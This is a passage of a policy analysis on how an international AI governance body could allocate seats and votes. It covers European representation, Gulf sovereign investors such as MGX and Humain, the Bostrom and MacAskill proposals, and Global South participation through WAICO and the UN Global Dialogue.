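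Canada depends on the United States for trade and defence, which makes it vulnerable to retaliation, but it has energy, researchers and a model developer of its own. Prime Minister Mark Carney wants to pool resources with other countries. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that Canada and Britain should stop competing to build AGI and concentrate on using AI throughout their economies. A Canadian government that took this advice would care more about reliable access to good models than about slowing anyone's AI development.

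These three governments would struggle to agree on chip exports or whether AI should advance more slowly. They could more easily agree that no country should suddenly lose access to a model and that all members should see the results of safety tests. A bloc would do better to take a short list of such demands to Washington than to seek a common AI policy first. It would also need to ban separate deals during the talks, because the countries with the most to offer would get the best private terms.

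### One European seat or several

Europe could send the EU, some of its member states, or both. The sixteen countries and unions proposed for the core of the AI summits include the EU and five of its members: France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The table shows how each option would change a council of those sixteen, assuming each seat has one vote and decisions need two thirds of the votes.

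| European arrangement | Total members | European votes | Could they block a decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One EU seat | 11 | 1 (9%) | No; a block needs 4 |
| Five national seats | 15 | 5 (33%) | No; a block needs 6 |
| EU and five national seats | 16 | 6 (38%) | Yes |
| All 27 national seats | 37 | 27 (73%) | Yes, and they could pass one alone |

The EU's own seat would give Europe a sixth vote, enough to veto a decision if all six voted together. The five national votes alone would fall one short. Other members, such as India or Brazil, could fairly ask why Europe should have six votes. With only one seat, Europe would be a much smaller part of the council and would have to agree on a single position.

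European countries do not always vote together, though. Brookings describes EU members competing over who hosts computing power, whose company leads and who pays. If they held national seats, these disputes would take place in the council, where Washington could exploit them. The Atlantic Council already sees a risk that AI relations between the EU and the United States will drift into unequal leverage and "ad hoc bargaining". A single EU seat would move the disputes to Brussels, which might make Europe's position stronger once agreed but slow to change in an emergency.

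Legal powers are a better basis for assigning seats on each body. The EU makes the rules for AI products in its market. Among Schwab and colleagues' twenty jurisdictions, only the EU has an evaluation body that can act on its findings. One EU seat therefore makes sense on a standards body, and national seats would mostly duplicate it. But the Dutch government issues the export licences for ASML's machines, and EU treaties leave national security to the member states. A body that limited chip supplies would need a promise from the Netherlands that the EU could not make on its behalf. With both an EU and a Dutch seat, a council of twelve would have two European votes, far too few to block a decision.

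France and Germany would resist losing their own seats, particularly if Britain kept one. One possible compromise is the system at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, where both the EU and its member states belong, but only one or the other votes on any given matter. An AI council could let the EU vote on product rules and the member states vote on chip exports and military questions. This would not reduce the number of people in the room, and the EU and its members would sometimes argue over who should vote. But it would stop Europe from counting twice, and whoever cast the vote could usually carry out the decision.

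## Decide what Gulf money should buy

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar have no frontier AI developer and control no essential step in making chips. They offer electricity, land and money from their sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds). MacAskill's nine founders include none of the three, though the UAE is among the sixteen proposed for the AI summits. A body that accepts their money has to decide whether the money buys votes, a share of the profits or both.

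### What the three states have invested

Abu Dhabi's state-backed investment firm, MGX, has invested in three competing American developers. In the first half of 2026 it co-led funding rounds of $30 billion for Anthropic and $122 billion for OpenAI. It also joined a $65 billion round for Anthropic and a $20 billion round for xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). Those amounts are totals from all investors, not MGX's share.

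MGX's profit gives a better idea of the scale. Its spokesperson put the unrealised gain on its Anthropic shares at about $20 billion at the closing price on 19 November, just after Anthropic's stock-market debut (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). The shares closed 8.5% lower the next day, and the gain will keep changing with the share price until MGX sells.

In July MGX closed a $49 billion fund for AI investments. Investors have promised this amount, and MGX collects it as it finds things to buy. Dina (2026) reports in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that the firm raised the money from outside investors, which will matter when deciding whose votes such a fund should cast.

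Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested again in Anthropic during its $65 billion funding round, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, mostly builds data centres at home. It belongs to the state's Public Investment Fund and the national oil company, Aramco.

### Data centres announced and data centres running

The largest Gulf project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which the two countries' presidents unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) puts the campus's planned size at five gigawatts (GW). The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster. The developer is G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

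The table separates plans from progress. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW).

| Project | Announced | Progress | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus | 5 GW | First 1 GW under construction; buildings for 200 MW finished | None confirmed; commissioning is starting |
| Humain, Oxagon on the Red Sea | 1.5 GW | First 100 MW under construction | None |
| Humain, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Humain invited bids in October 2026 | None |
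| Humain's expansion with Nvidia | Up to 84 MW | First chips due in late 2026 | No figure |

Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports the Abu Dhabi progress. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) and *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) cover the two Saudi sites. Humain plans more than six gigawatts across Saudi Arabia and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors for this in September, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

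Humain's latest loans show that its chips lag far behind its plans. In November a Saudi state infrastructure fund agreed to lend it up to $293 million for chips that draw about 25 megawatts. The same fund will lend up to $373 million for grid connections that could supply a gigawatt, forty times as much. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) interprets this as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips. The bet may be sensible, but Humain will need many more chips before it can use that much power to train models. The loans also turned only about half of a non-binding agreement from January into contracts.

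If G42 finishes the Abu Dhabi campus, its five gigawatts would match Belfield's estimate for a single frontier training run in 2030. The 200 megawatts now being commissioned are 4% of that, but could still power roughly 64,000 processors. This assumes the same power use per processor as at Humain, which expects about 27,000 processors to use 84 megawatts, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). A body that limited training runs would want inspectors at the site as soon as it opened.

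The host government may not be the main user of these chips. Fifty of Humain's 84 megawatts are for an American customer that the company has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

### Chip approvals and the war with Iran

All these plans depend on American permission to import chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors each to G42 and Humain. In July 2026 it let the Emirati government, G42 and other approved companies import advanced AI chips without a licence, as Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. MGX still needs licences, but the department promised to look favourably on its applications. Saudi Arabia and Qatar did not get the same treatment.

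In return for this access, the UAE had agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

The war that began in February 2026 has made Gulf data centres riskier. In March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is close to an air base that hosts American troops.

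Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. The first phase would continue with added protection, but the rest would probably become a network of sites across the country, some underground. Officials were considering air defences and putting the most sensitive data inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how this would affect the cost or timetable, and G42 said work was going as planned.

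The war also helped the UAE to get chips. In explaining the July rule, the Commerce Department said the country had "played a key role" in advancing American interests during the strikes on Iran. A joint AI project would find it easier than before to fill its Gulf data centres with chips, but it would need spare capacity elsewhere in case an attack put those data centres out of action.

### Three ways to reward an investor

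Suppose a Gulf state puts $50 billion into a joint project that costs $1 trillion. The members could reward it in three ways.

| Reward | Share of profits | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Full seat | Whatever the members agree | One vote, the same as any other member |
| Financial return only | 5% | None |
| Votes in proportion to investment | 5% | 5% of the votes |

A full seat is the most generous option if every member has one vote, because the Gulf state would have as much say as Japan or Germany on questions that have nothing to do with money. It is also hard to price, because if $50 billion buys a vote, members will have to explain why $40 billion does not.

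Giving Gulf states a financial return but no votes would separate investment from control, and large investors already accept such terms. After Anthropic's stock-market listing, Amazon held 14.6% of its shares and Google 13.4%, none with votes on general matters, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*. But both companies also sell Anthropic computing power, and a state that worries about who will control AGI might not accept a financial return alone.

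Votes in proportion to contributions give a Gulf investor some influence, but less than larger contributors have. They suit a joint laboratory, where the members are deciding how to spend their own money. They make much less sense for an inspection body, because a country's wealth is not evidence of whether a training run is safe.

### What shares in an AI company would control

Gulf states could also take part without a new international organisation. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes a model in which one or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. The host government, most likely the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them, impose special taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares.

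Bostrom thinks property law, which courts and investors already understand, may hold up better under pressure than a new treaty body. Powerful people in many countries would have money in the companies and so have a reason to oppose a government takeover. Rival states could buy a stake instead of racing, though Bostrom accepts that some would probably race anyway.

How much control foreigners got would depend on the type of share they held. Bostrom's example has three types, which carry one, ten and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The company could restrict the other two types to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI, and give some of the 1,000-vote shares to founders. There would also be a high limit on how much of the company any one country could own, which Bostrom suggests setting at 20%.

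A large stake might carry little control. Suppose a company has 100,000 shares. The founders hold 100 shares with 1,000 votes each, and every other share has one vote. The founders would have just over half the votes with 0.1% of the shares. A Gulf fund that owned 20,000 ordinary shares would receive 20% of the profits but have only 10% of the votes.

Anthropic's actual structure is stricter. Its co-founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board. According to Zinner, the trust elects four directors and the general vote elects three. So a sovereign wealth fund that bought every ordinary voting share could not elect any directors without the founders' agreement.

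Investors can also gain influence through contracts. Some of Anthropic's suppliers can decide, under agreed conditions, when it receives further financing. Zinner finds no sign that they have used these rights to pressure the company, but a state fund could ask for similar terms.

The host government would keep the powers that matter most for safety and access. It could stop the company from releasing a model or developing a better one. An American committee that reviews foreign investment can also block a large stake or restrict the foreign owner's votes and access to information. MGX helped lead one Anthropic funding round in February 2026 and joined another in May. But when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two best models in June, Emiratis lost access along with everyone else.

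A government that hosts data centres would have more leverage than one that only owns shares. Bostrom notes that a host government could seize the data centres as a last resort if the United States broke its promises. He also describes a gentler safeguard, in which data centres keep running only while enough participating countries send a coded signal. Shutting them down would therefore take a large group of countries.

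Bostrom argues that his model would be fairer than an American government project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from zero (everyone has the same) to one (a single person has everything). Worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. The comparison is a useful argument against nationalisation, but both numbers describe extreme inequality. It also equates owning shares with having influence, which is doubtful when a state fund holds the shares for people who cannot vote out its managers.

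### What a seat would cost in MacAskill's project

Under MacAskill's proposal, later members could buy up to 23% of the project's equity between them, and any country with more than 1% of the investment would have a representative on the board. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the whole project cost that much, a board seat would cost just over $10 billion and the full 23% would cost $230 billion. At most 22 later members could get seats by buying equity, because 23 of them would need more than 23%.

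Gulf states could afford to buy seats. The gain MGX reported on its Anthropic shares would pay for almost two. An investment the size of MGX's $49 billion fund would buy 4.9% of the equity, while the eight founders other than the United States would average less than 2% each.

A minimum seat, at $10 billion, would give a country only about 1% of the votes, compared with 52% for the United States. Its main value would therefore be what the representative could learn in meetings and the chance to argue before a vote. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE could have three representatives for a little over $30 billion, but their combined 3% of the votes would rarely change a result.

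The price could also rise after a country joined. MacAskill would sell the equity in stages to pay for successive training runs, and he mentions $10 trillion as a possible later cost. The 1% threshold would then be $100 billion. A state that had paid $10 billion and added nothing would hold 0.1%, unless the treaty protected early buyers. Forethought's draft treaty does not specify what would happen to that state's seat.

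### Whether a state fund is a company or a country

Companies could buy equity in MacAskill's project but not vote. This rule works for Microsoft, but it is unclear whether it works for MGX, a company that serves a government's strategy and invests other people's money.

If the project treated MGX as a company, the UAE could get around the rule by investing directly from its treasury. If it treated MGX as a country, the UAE would get votes for outside investors' money. Suppose the government supplied $9.8 billion of a $49 billion investment and outsiders supplied the rest. Counting the whole investment would give the UAE 4.9% of the votes. Counting only the government's share would leave it just short of a board seat.

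The second method is fairer, because a foreign pension fund that invests with MGX has not agreed to strengthen Abu Dhabi's vote. The project would have to identify each fund's investors, then add up each government's money across all the funds. Otherwise a state could spread its money among several funds to avoid a limit on national ownership. Bostrom's 20% limit would need the same rule.

Who controls an investor also matters. G42 is legally a company, but its controlling owner is responsible for the UAE's national security. If G42 bought equity as a private investor, the project could not assume that information G42 received would not reach the UAE government. One solution would be to let only governments hold voting equity and require them to declare every company they control. State-controlled companies could still invest for profit, but would receive no more information than other investors.

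### What members would gain

Capital is the most obvious benefit. MacAskill expects raising $1 trillion for one project to be politically hard, and a Gulf ruler can commit billions without persuading a parliament to raise taxes. But there are other sources of capital. AI companies raised a record $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, more than eight times the size of MGX's fund. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the accompanying private share sale. Gulf money would make a joint project easier, but a body that could raise the money elsewhere has little reason to give up control in exchange for it.

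The Gulf could also supply electricity, but that supply is limited too. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi campus, at full capacity, could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. MacAskill's plan would use no Gulf electricity, because it puts every project data centre on a founding member's territory. The founders would have to change that rule before offering a vote in exchange for energy.

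The diplomatic argument is that these states might otherwise join a bloc led by China. The UAE and Qatar already belong to Pax Silica, and the UAE gave up its AI ties with China in exchange for chips, without getting any say over American AI development. This suggests chip access alone can keep a Gulf state on the American side for now. China would struggle to replace those chips while Huawei's output is so far below Nvidia's. But if Chinese chips improve, Gulf states' threats to switch to China will become more credible. A treaty with some voting rights might also last longer than a licence that Washington can withdraw.

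### What members would risk

All three states are monarchies whose citizens cannot vote their rulers out. A powerful AI system could help such a government watch its population and suppress opposition. MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies partly because he thinks few democratic leaders want to become dictators.

Supporters of inclusion can reply that a country with 5% of the votes could not direct the project, and that it can buy surveillance tools whether or not it belongs. This reply works for minor decisions but is weaker when a vote on a major one, such as releasing model weights, is close. The United States would need other members' support for major decisions and might offer a Gulf government something in return for its votes. Members could reduce this danger by giving investors votes on budgets and building sites but not on what the AI may do.

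Investors in AI also have a financial interest in its progress. MGX owns shares in three leading developers, so a halt to training could cost the UAE billions of dollars. It could cost the United States much more, but nobody could sensibly exclude that country from an agreement to limit training. A body could at least make members disclose their holdings, and could keep those with large stakes off the panel that decides whether a company has broken the rules.

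Technology could also leak through the Gulf to third countries. The UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China partly addresses this risk, but the July rule removed the licence checks that let American officials stop individual shipments. Washington could restore the checks for future purchases, but it could not as easily recover chips that had already arrived or information that an Emirati representative had heard at a board meeting. Inspectors could count the chips, and MacAskill's plan would give later members no part of the model weights, so general knowledge of the project would be harder to protect than the chips or the weights.

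Finally, a published price would mean seats were for sale. A rich monarchy could find $10 billion more easily than a much larger but poorer democracy. There is already concern about Gulf money buying influence in Washington. MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company tied to Donald Trump's family. After the July rule promised MGX favourable treatment, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the commerce secretary testify about it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

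The timing does not prove that the investment bought the rule. The Commerce Department gave other reasons, including the UAE's help against Iran. It also mentioned the UAE's direct investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States, so money openly counted in the country's favour. Defenders of paid seats could say that a fixed price is better than private favours because everyone can see what each country paid and received. That is true only if the body also bans side payments to officials and their families. Otherwise a country that had paid for its seat could still buy more influence privately.

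### Terms for a Gulf member

A sensible default would be to give Gulf investors a financial return and keep votes for contributions the body cannot easily replace. In a joint laboratory, each Gulf government could have votes on spending in proportion to its own money invested, up to a national limit that applies to all its funds combined. In a body that limits training, investment should buy no votes.

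In that kind of body, hosting data centres gives a country a better claim to a seat than investing in AI companies, because inspectors need the host's permission to enter. Saudi Arabia and the UAE could earn places on an inspection committee by hosting, but Qatar's shares in Anthropic would not qualify it. The body should count only computing capacity that inspectors have seen running. If it counted announced capacity, the Saudi company Humain could claim more than six gigawatts today, and Saudi Arabia would outrank the UAE even though the UAE has finished its first buildings.

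## Decide how the Global South is represented

MacAskill's nine founding countries include none from the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. The sixteen countries proposed for the AI summits include India and, if it counts as part of the Global South, China. Most other Global South countries have no frontier AI developer, control no chokepoint and have no large sovereign wealth fund, so they cannot bargain or buy their way in. The body can include them by giving each a vote, letting some represent others, or offering benefits without a vote.

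### The countries left out

In its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined which countries took part in a sample of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles, the Bletchley declaration and the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of them, and only seven countries took part in all of them.

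The second figure partly reflects the sample. One of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so no more than seven countries could have been in every one. People also apply the figures too broadly. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024), for example, describes them as covering all existing documents on AI governance, but the sample left out UN bodies such as UNESCO, whose members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The figure of 118 is still good evidence that most governments had no part in the initiatives that rich countries started.

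Some governments were absent because nobody invited them, and others probably lacked the capacity to attend. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, report that 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access. By July 2025, only about 13 African countries had introduced an AI strategy or a draft policy. A government that has not decided what it wants from AI will struggle to use a seat, so a body that offers one may also have to pay for staff and technical advice.

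The main change since 2024 is that countries can now turn to two organisations open to any state, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and the UN Global Dialogue. A rough comparison of the lists suggests that at least 25 of WAICO's first 37 signatories took part in none of the seven sampled initiatives. But around 90 of the 118 countries that took part in none of them have not signed WAICO's agreement either.

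### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang of China proposed WAICO in July 2025. No country had formally announced that it would join until 29 signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table uses the regional grouping from SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, which places Russia in Asia.

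| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| The Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
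| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by November but did not name the newest, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members have nearly half the world's population. Their share is about 40% according to UN population figures, and China accounts for more than two fifths of that. India, the most populous country, has not signed.

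The WAICO agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry said China was the first state to ratify, so the agreement still needed two more ratifications at that point.

The treaty gives every member a seat on the Council, which makes the decisions. Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, explains that two thirds of the members must be present and must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, a meeting would need 26, and 18 votes could then pass a decision. If all 38 voted, the thirteen African signatories in the table could block a decision by voting together, which is more power than any proposal for a smaller club gives African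 governments.

Magliveras worries that with only three ratifications, two WAICO members could hold a meeting and one vote could carry a decision. One vote would be enough only if the other member abstained, because a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. Even so, WAICO would be closer to a bilateral arrangement than a world organisation until more signatories ratified.

China has no veto under these rules. Its influence is more likely to come from hosting the headquarters, supplying the technology and paying for projects. Members will owe annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has ten classes plus one for the least developed countries. WAICO can also accept money from governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves. A poor member would have the same vote as China on approving projects, but could not easily propose one that China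 declined to fund.

That vote also covers a narrow range of decisions. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions are to match countries that need AI with suppliers, train people, coordinate standards and encourage open-source development. Magliveras thinks it could eventually produce binding rules, but none of the functions he lists would let it inspect a data centre or stop a training run. Equal votes in WAICO therefore give developing countries a say over cooperation and aid but almost none over how Chinese companies build frontier models.

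The aid is modest so far. Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If China divided them equally among the 134 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, each would get seven or eight places a year. Free access to capable Chinese models is probably worth much more, but countries can download the models without joining an organization.

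Joining WAICO does not commit a government to Chinese technology. Three days before Tanzania signed WAICO's agreement, *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) quoted the head of the country's information technology commission as saying "America leads the pack" in AI. He was developing a national model that local companies could build on with either Chinese or American systems. Cameroon, another signatory, was testing a model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Kazakhstan has signed both WAICO's agreement and the American-led Pax Silica declaration, and Kenya belongs to the international network of AI testing institutes.

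American officials warn that Chinese partnerships turn into dependence on Chinese infrastructure and poor technical standards. The worry is reasonable, and Capelouto found that many officials from developing countries shared it. But he reports that the American order of June 2026, which cut off Anthropic's two best models, increased other countries' interest in technological independence from the United States. A government that fears relying on either power has good reason to join groups on both sides.

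### The UN Global Dialogue and its scientific panel

Unlike WAICO, the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance doesn't require governments to ratify a treaty. The UN report that counted the 118 absent countries recommended this regular policy dialogue and a scientific panel, and the General Assembly approved both by consensus in August 2025 after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica. António Guterres promised at the launch that "every country will have a seat at the table of AI", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

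Only the United States spoke against the idea. Its representative, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China sided with developing countries and said that AI governance should not become a game for a club of rich nations. Before the Dialogue met, CSIS concluded that American opposition made it much less relevant in the short term.

The first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, produced a proposal to link the many existing AI initiatives instead of creating a regulator above them. Supporters call this a "Dialogue of Dialogues". Chatham House reports that Costa Rica suggested aiming for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would agree on terms, risk categories, formats for reporting incidents, and methods for testing models in several languages. A small developer in Kenya or Peru could then test a product once and use the results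 in several markets.

That would help countries that are mainly users of AI, and it does not depend on Washington. The Dialogue offers them much less on military AI, which its mandate excludes, or on the largest training runs, where it can only ask the United States and China to explain themselves. It could also lose momentum after Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. The next Secretary-General cannot abolish it without the General Assembly, but Chatham House warns that the UN may give it less priority.

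The panel's members instead serve as individual experts, and the General Assembly's resolution allows no more than two of the same nationality. CSIS describes a disagreement over their independence, in which many Western governments wanted experts chosen on merit and many in the Global South stressed that states should shape the panel. Both positions are understandable, because an expert who takes instructions from a ministry is a poor judge of evidence, but a panel of independent experts cannot consent to anything on a government's behalf. A power-sharing body could use a similar panel to interpret inspectors' findings, but governments would still need to vote on how to respond.

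### Fifteen initiatives compared by entry rule and purpose

The June 2026 study by Guey and colleagues, which coded fifteen AI initiatives, gives some idea of what WAICO adds. They scored how much each initiative's founding text emphasised certain principles, using 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of the scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

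They also scored breadth of membership from 0 for a closed club to 1 for an initiative open to everyone. The table gives seven of the fifteen results.

| Initiative | Entry rule | Orientation | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| African Union AI strategy | Regional | +1.5 | 0.33 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| UN Global Dialogue and panel | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 |
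| Global Partnership on AI | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| Council of Europe convention | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 |

Guey and colleagues found no established multilateral body that was open to any state, set no test of political values and built its agenda around development. Only WAICO's proposed design and an earlier Chinese declaration combined all three. They also found that none of the eight Western and like-minded initiatives put a high emphasis on closing the gap between rich and poor countries, while six of the other seven did.

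The index somewhat exaggerates the contrast. It has three principles on one side and two on the other, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1 instead of zero. UNESCO's recommendation, which is open to every state, also scores +1, so WAICO's position may be less unusual than it looks. The scores also depend on judgement, and nobody had yet tested whether other coders would assign the same scores.

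The study predates WAICO's treaty, so the researchers worked from Chinese statements of intent. They predicted that most members would be developing countries, and most of the signatories are. They predicted no political condition for joining, and the treaty opens membership to all states, although the Council must approve each application. They also predicted little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, an OECD-linked group that ties membership to human rights and democratic values. Only three of the 37 named signatories (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) are full members of that group.

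WAICO's June score of one out of five for formal organisation is now out of date. It scored low because it had little beyond a name, a host city and a purpose, but its treaty has since provided for a secretariat, voting rules, a budget and a defined membership. WAICO has settled who may vote sooner than most new organisations do, but it has not yet shown that its votes decide anything important.

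### Four ways to include many countries

A power-sharing body could give each member an equal vote, as WAICO does, but it would then have to run a council of more than a hundred governments or leave urgent decisions to a smaller group. The table compares the main alternatives.

| Form | How it works | Existing example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full membership | Every country has a seat and a vote | UN General Assembly | Worth little if a smaller council takes the important decisions |
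| Rotating regional seats | Each region fills a set number of council seats for fixed terms | Elected members of the UN Security Council | Most countries are off the council at any time |
| One director for a group of states | Several countries choose one person to sit and vote for them | Executive board of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) | The director has one position even when the group is divided |
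| Benefits without votes | Countries receive money, training or access to models | MacAskill's offer to non-members | Those with votes can change the terms |

Rotation gives each country real power, but only rarely. Suppose an AI council gave Africa's 54 states two seats with two-year terms. On average, one new country would join each year, so each would get a turn every 54 years. Africa has three seats on the UN Security Council, where strict rotation would still take 36 years. In practice, larger countries tend to serve more often, so smaller ones wait longer. A country's term might also begin just after the council had made the decision that mattered most to it.

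With group directors, each of the two Africans on the council would speak for 27 countries. Every country would always be represented, and the directors could serve long enough to learn how inspections and model evaluations work. But an IMF director who represents several countries must cast all their votes the same way, which is a problem when they disagree. Under that rule, if Kenya wanted to allow a large training run and Ethiopia wanted to stop it, their shared director could only side with one of them or abstain.

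Unlike the IMF, an AI body could let directors split their votes according to their members' instructions, which would record disagreement more accurately. This would slow emergency decisions, because directors would have to consult every government they represent. To limit the delay, the body could require consultation for changes to the rules but let directors use their own judgement when an inspector reports a breach.

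Benefits without votes are the easiest to offer, and some governments might prefer them. A country with urgent needs in health or education may care more about a reliable supply of good models than about a vote on training limits. But it has no protection if the members later cut the supply. The Global Fund for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria reduces this risk by giving half of the voting seats on its board to donors and half to developing countries and the communities and civil-society groups that work there. An AI fund could do the same, giving recipients a vote only on the fund itself.

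### India's share of MacAskill's project

MacAskill's project mainly offers the Global South benefits, but it might also give India a seat on the board. It would split the 10% of equity for countries in good standing into two parts, giving out 5% equally between countries and 5% by population. A country's share is therefore:

share = 5% ÷ number of eligible countries + 5% × (its population ÷ their combined population)

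India has about 1.46 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people. If all 193 UN members were eligible, India would get about 0.03% from the equal half and 0.89% from the population half. The total, 0.92%, is just too small for a seat on the project's board, which requires more than 1% of the investment. The result changes if some countries do not share in the reserve.

| Countries that share the reserved equity | India's share | Above 1%? |
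|---|---|---|
| All UN members | 0.92% | No |
| All except the nine founders | 1.01% | Barely |
| All except China | 1.1% | Yes |
| All except the nine founders and China | 1.2% | Yes |

So India's representation could depend on whether the founders share in the reserve on top of their own equity, or on whether China is in good standing that year. If China started keeping to the training limit, India could lose its board seat, which MacAskill surely did not intend.

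It is also unclear whether reserved equity counts as investment, since countries would receive it without paying. If it counts and all UN members share it, India could cross the threshold by buying about another 0.1% of the equity, for about $1 billion in a $1 trillion project. If not, India would have to buy its whole stake, for just over $10 billion. The treaty could settle this by giving a seat to any country with more than 1% of the equity, however the country got it, and by fixing each country's reserved share for several years at a time.

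Apart from China, no other country from the Global South would come close to a seat through the reserve. Indonesia, the next largest, would get about 0.2%. Africa's 54 states would together receive about 2.3%, because the half shared equally among countries favours a continent with many of them. If they could pool their equity and choose a joint representative, Africa would qualify for a seat and could perhaps argue for two. MacAskill's rule gives seats only to individual countries, so it would need another clause to allow this.

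The half divided equally among countries also produces odd results. In a $1 trillion project, each country's equal share would be worth about $260 million at cost. That is more than $25,000 per person for Tuvalu, which has roughly 10,000 people, while India's entire share would be worth about $6 per person. Small states may deserve some extra weight, because a purely population-based system would leave them with almost nothing, but it is hard to see why profits should be split equally among countries just because each is recognized as a state.

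The reserve is better understood as a way to share wealth than control. Even if all the reserved equity carried votes, it would have 10% of the total, far below the third needed to block a major decision.

### Whether being affected is enough for a vote

The moral case for including the Global South is that people should have a say in decisions that greatly affect them. If advanced AI could put much of the world out of work or cause a catastrophe, decisions about it greatly affect everyone.

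A wider group would also notice different problems. Okolo and Raji note that the African Union's 2024 AI strategy has a separate category for environmental harm, covering electronic waste, carbon emissions and the threat that data centres pose to water supplies. Another covers risks to African values, including the loss of local knowledge and the use of AI to spread misinformation. The EU's AI Act instead sorts systems by how dangerous their uses are. A council of rich countries could easily leave the African concerns off its agenda, even if it didn't reject them.

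This argument supports hearing from affected countries more strongly than it supports giving each an equal vote. A government may also represent its people badly. CSIS asks how undemocratic states will use their influence in the UN process, and several of WAICO's signatories are dictatorships. But the same objection applies to China and to Gulf monarchies with money to invest, which supporters of power-sharing are often willing to include because they are useful. It would be inconsistent to require democracy only of countries too poor to matter for other reasons.

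### Whether consent makes rules easier to enforce

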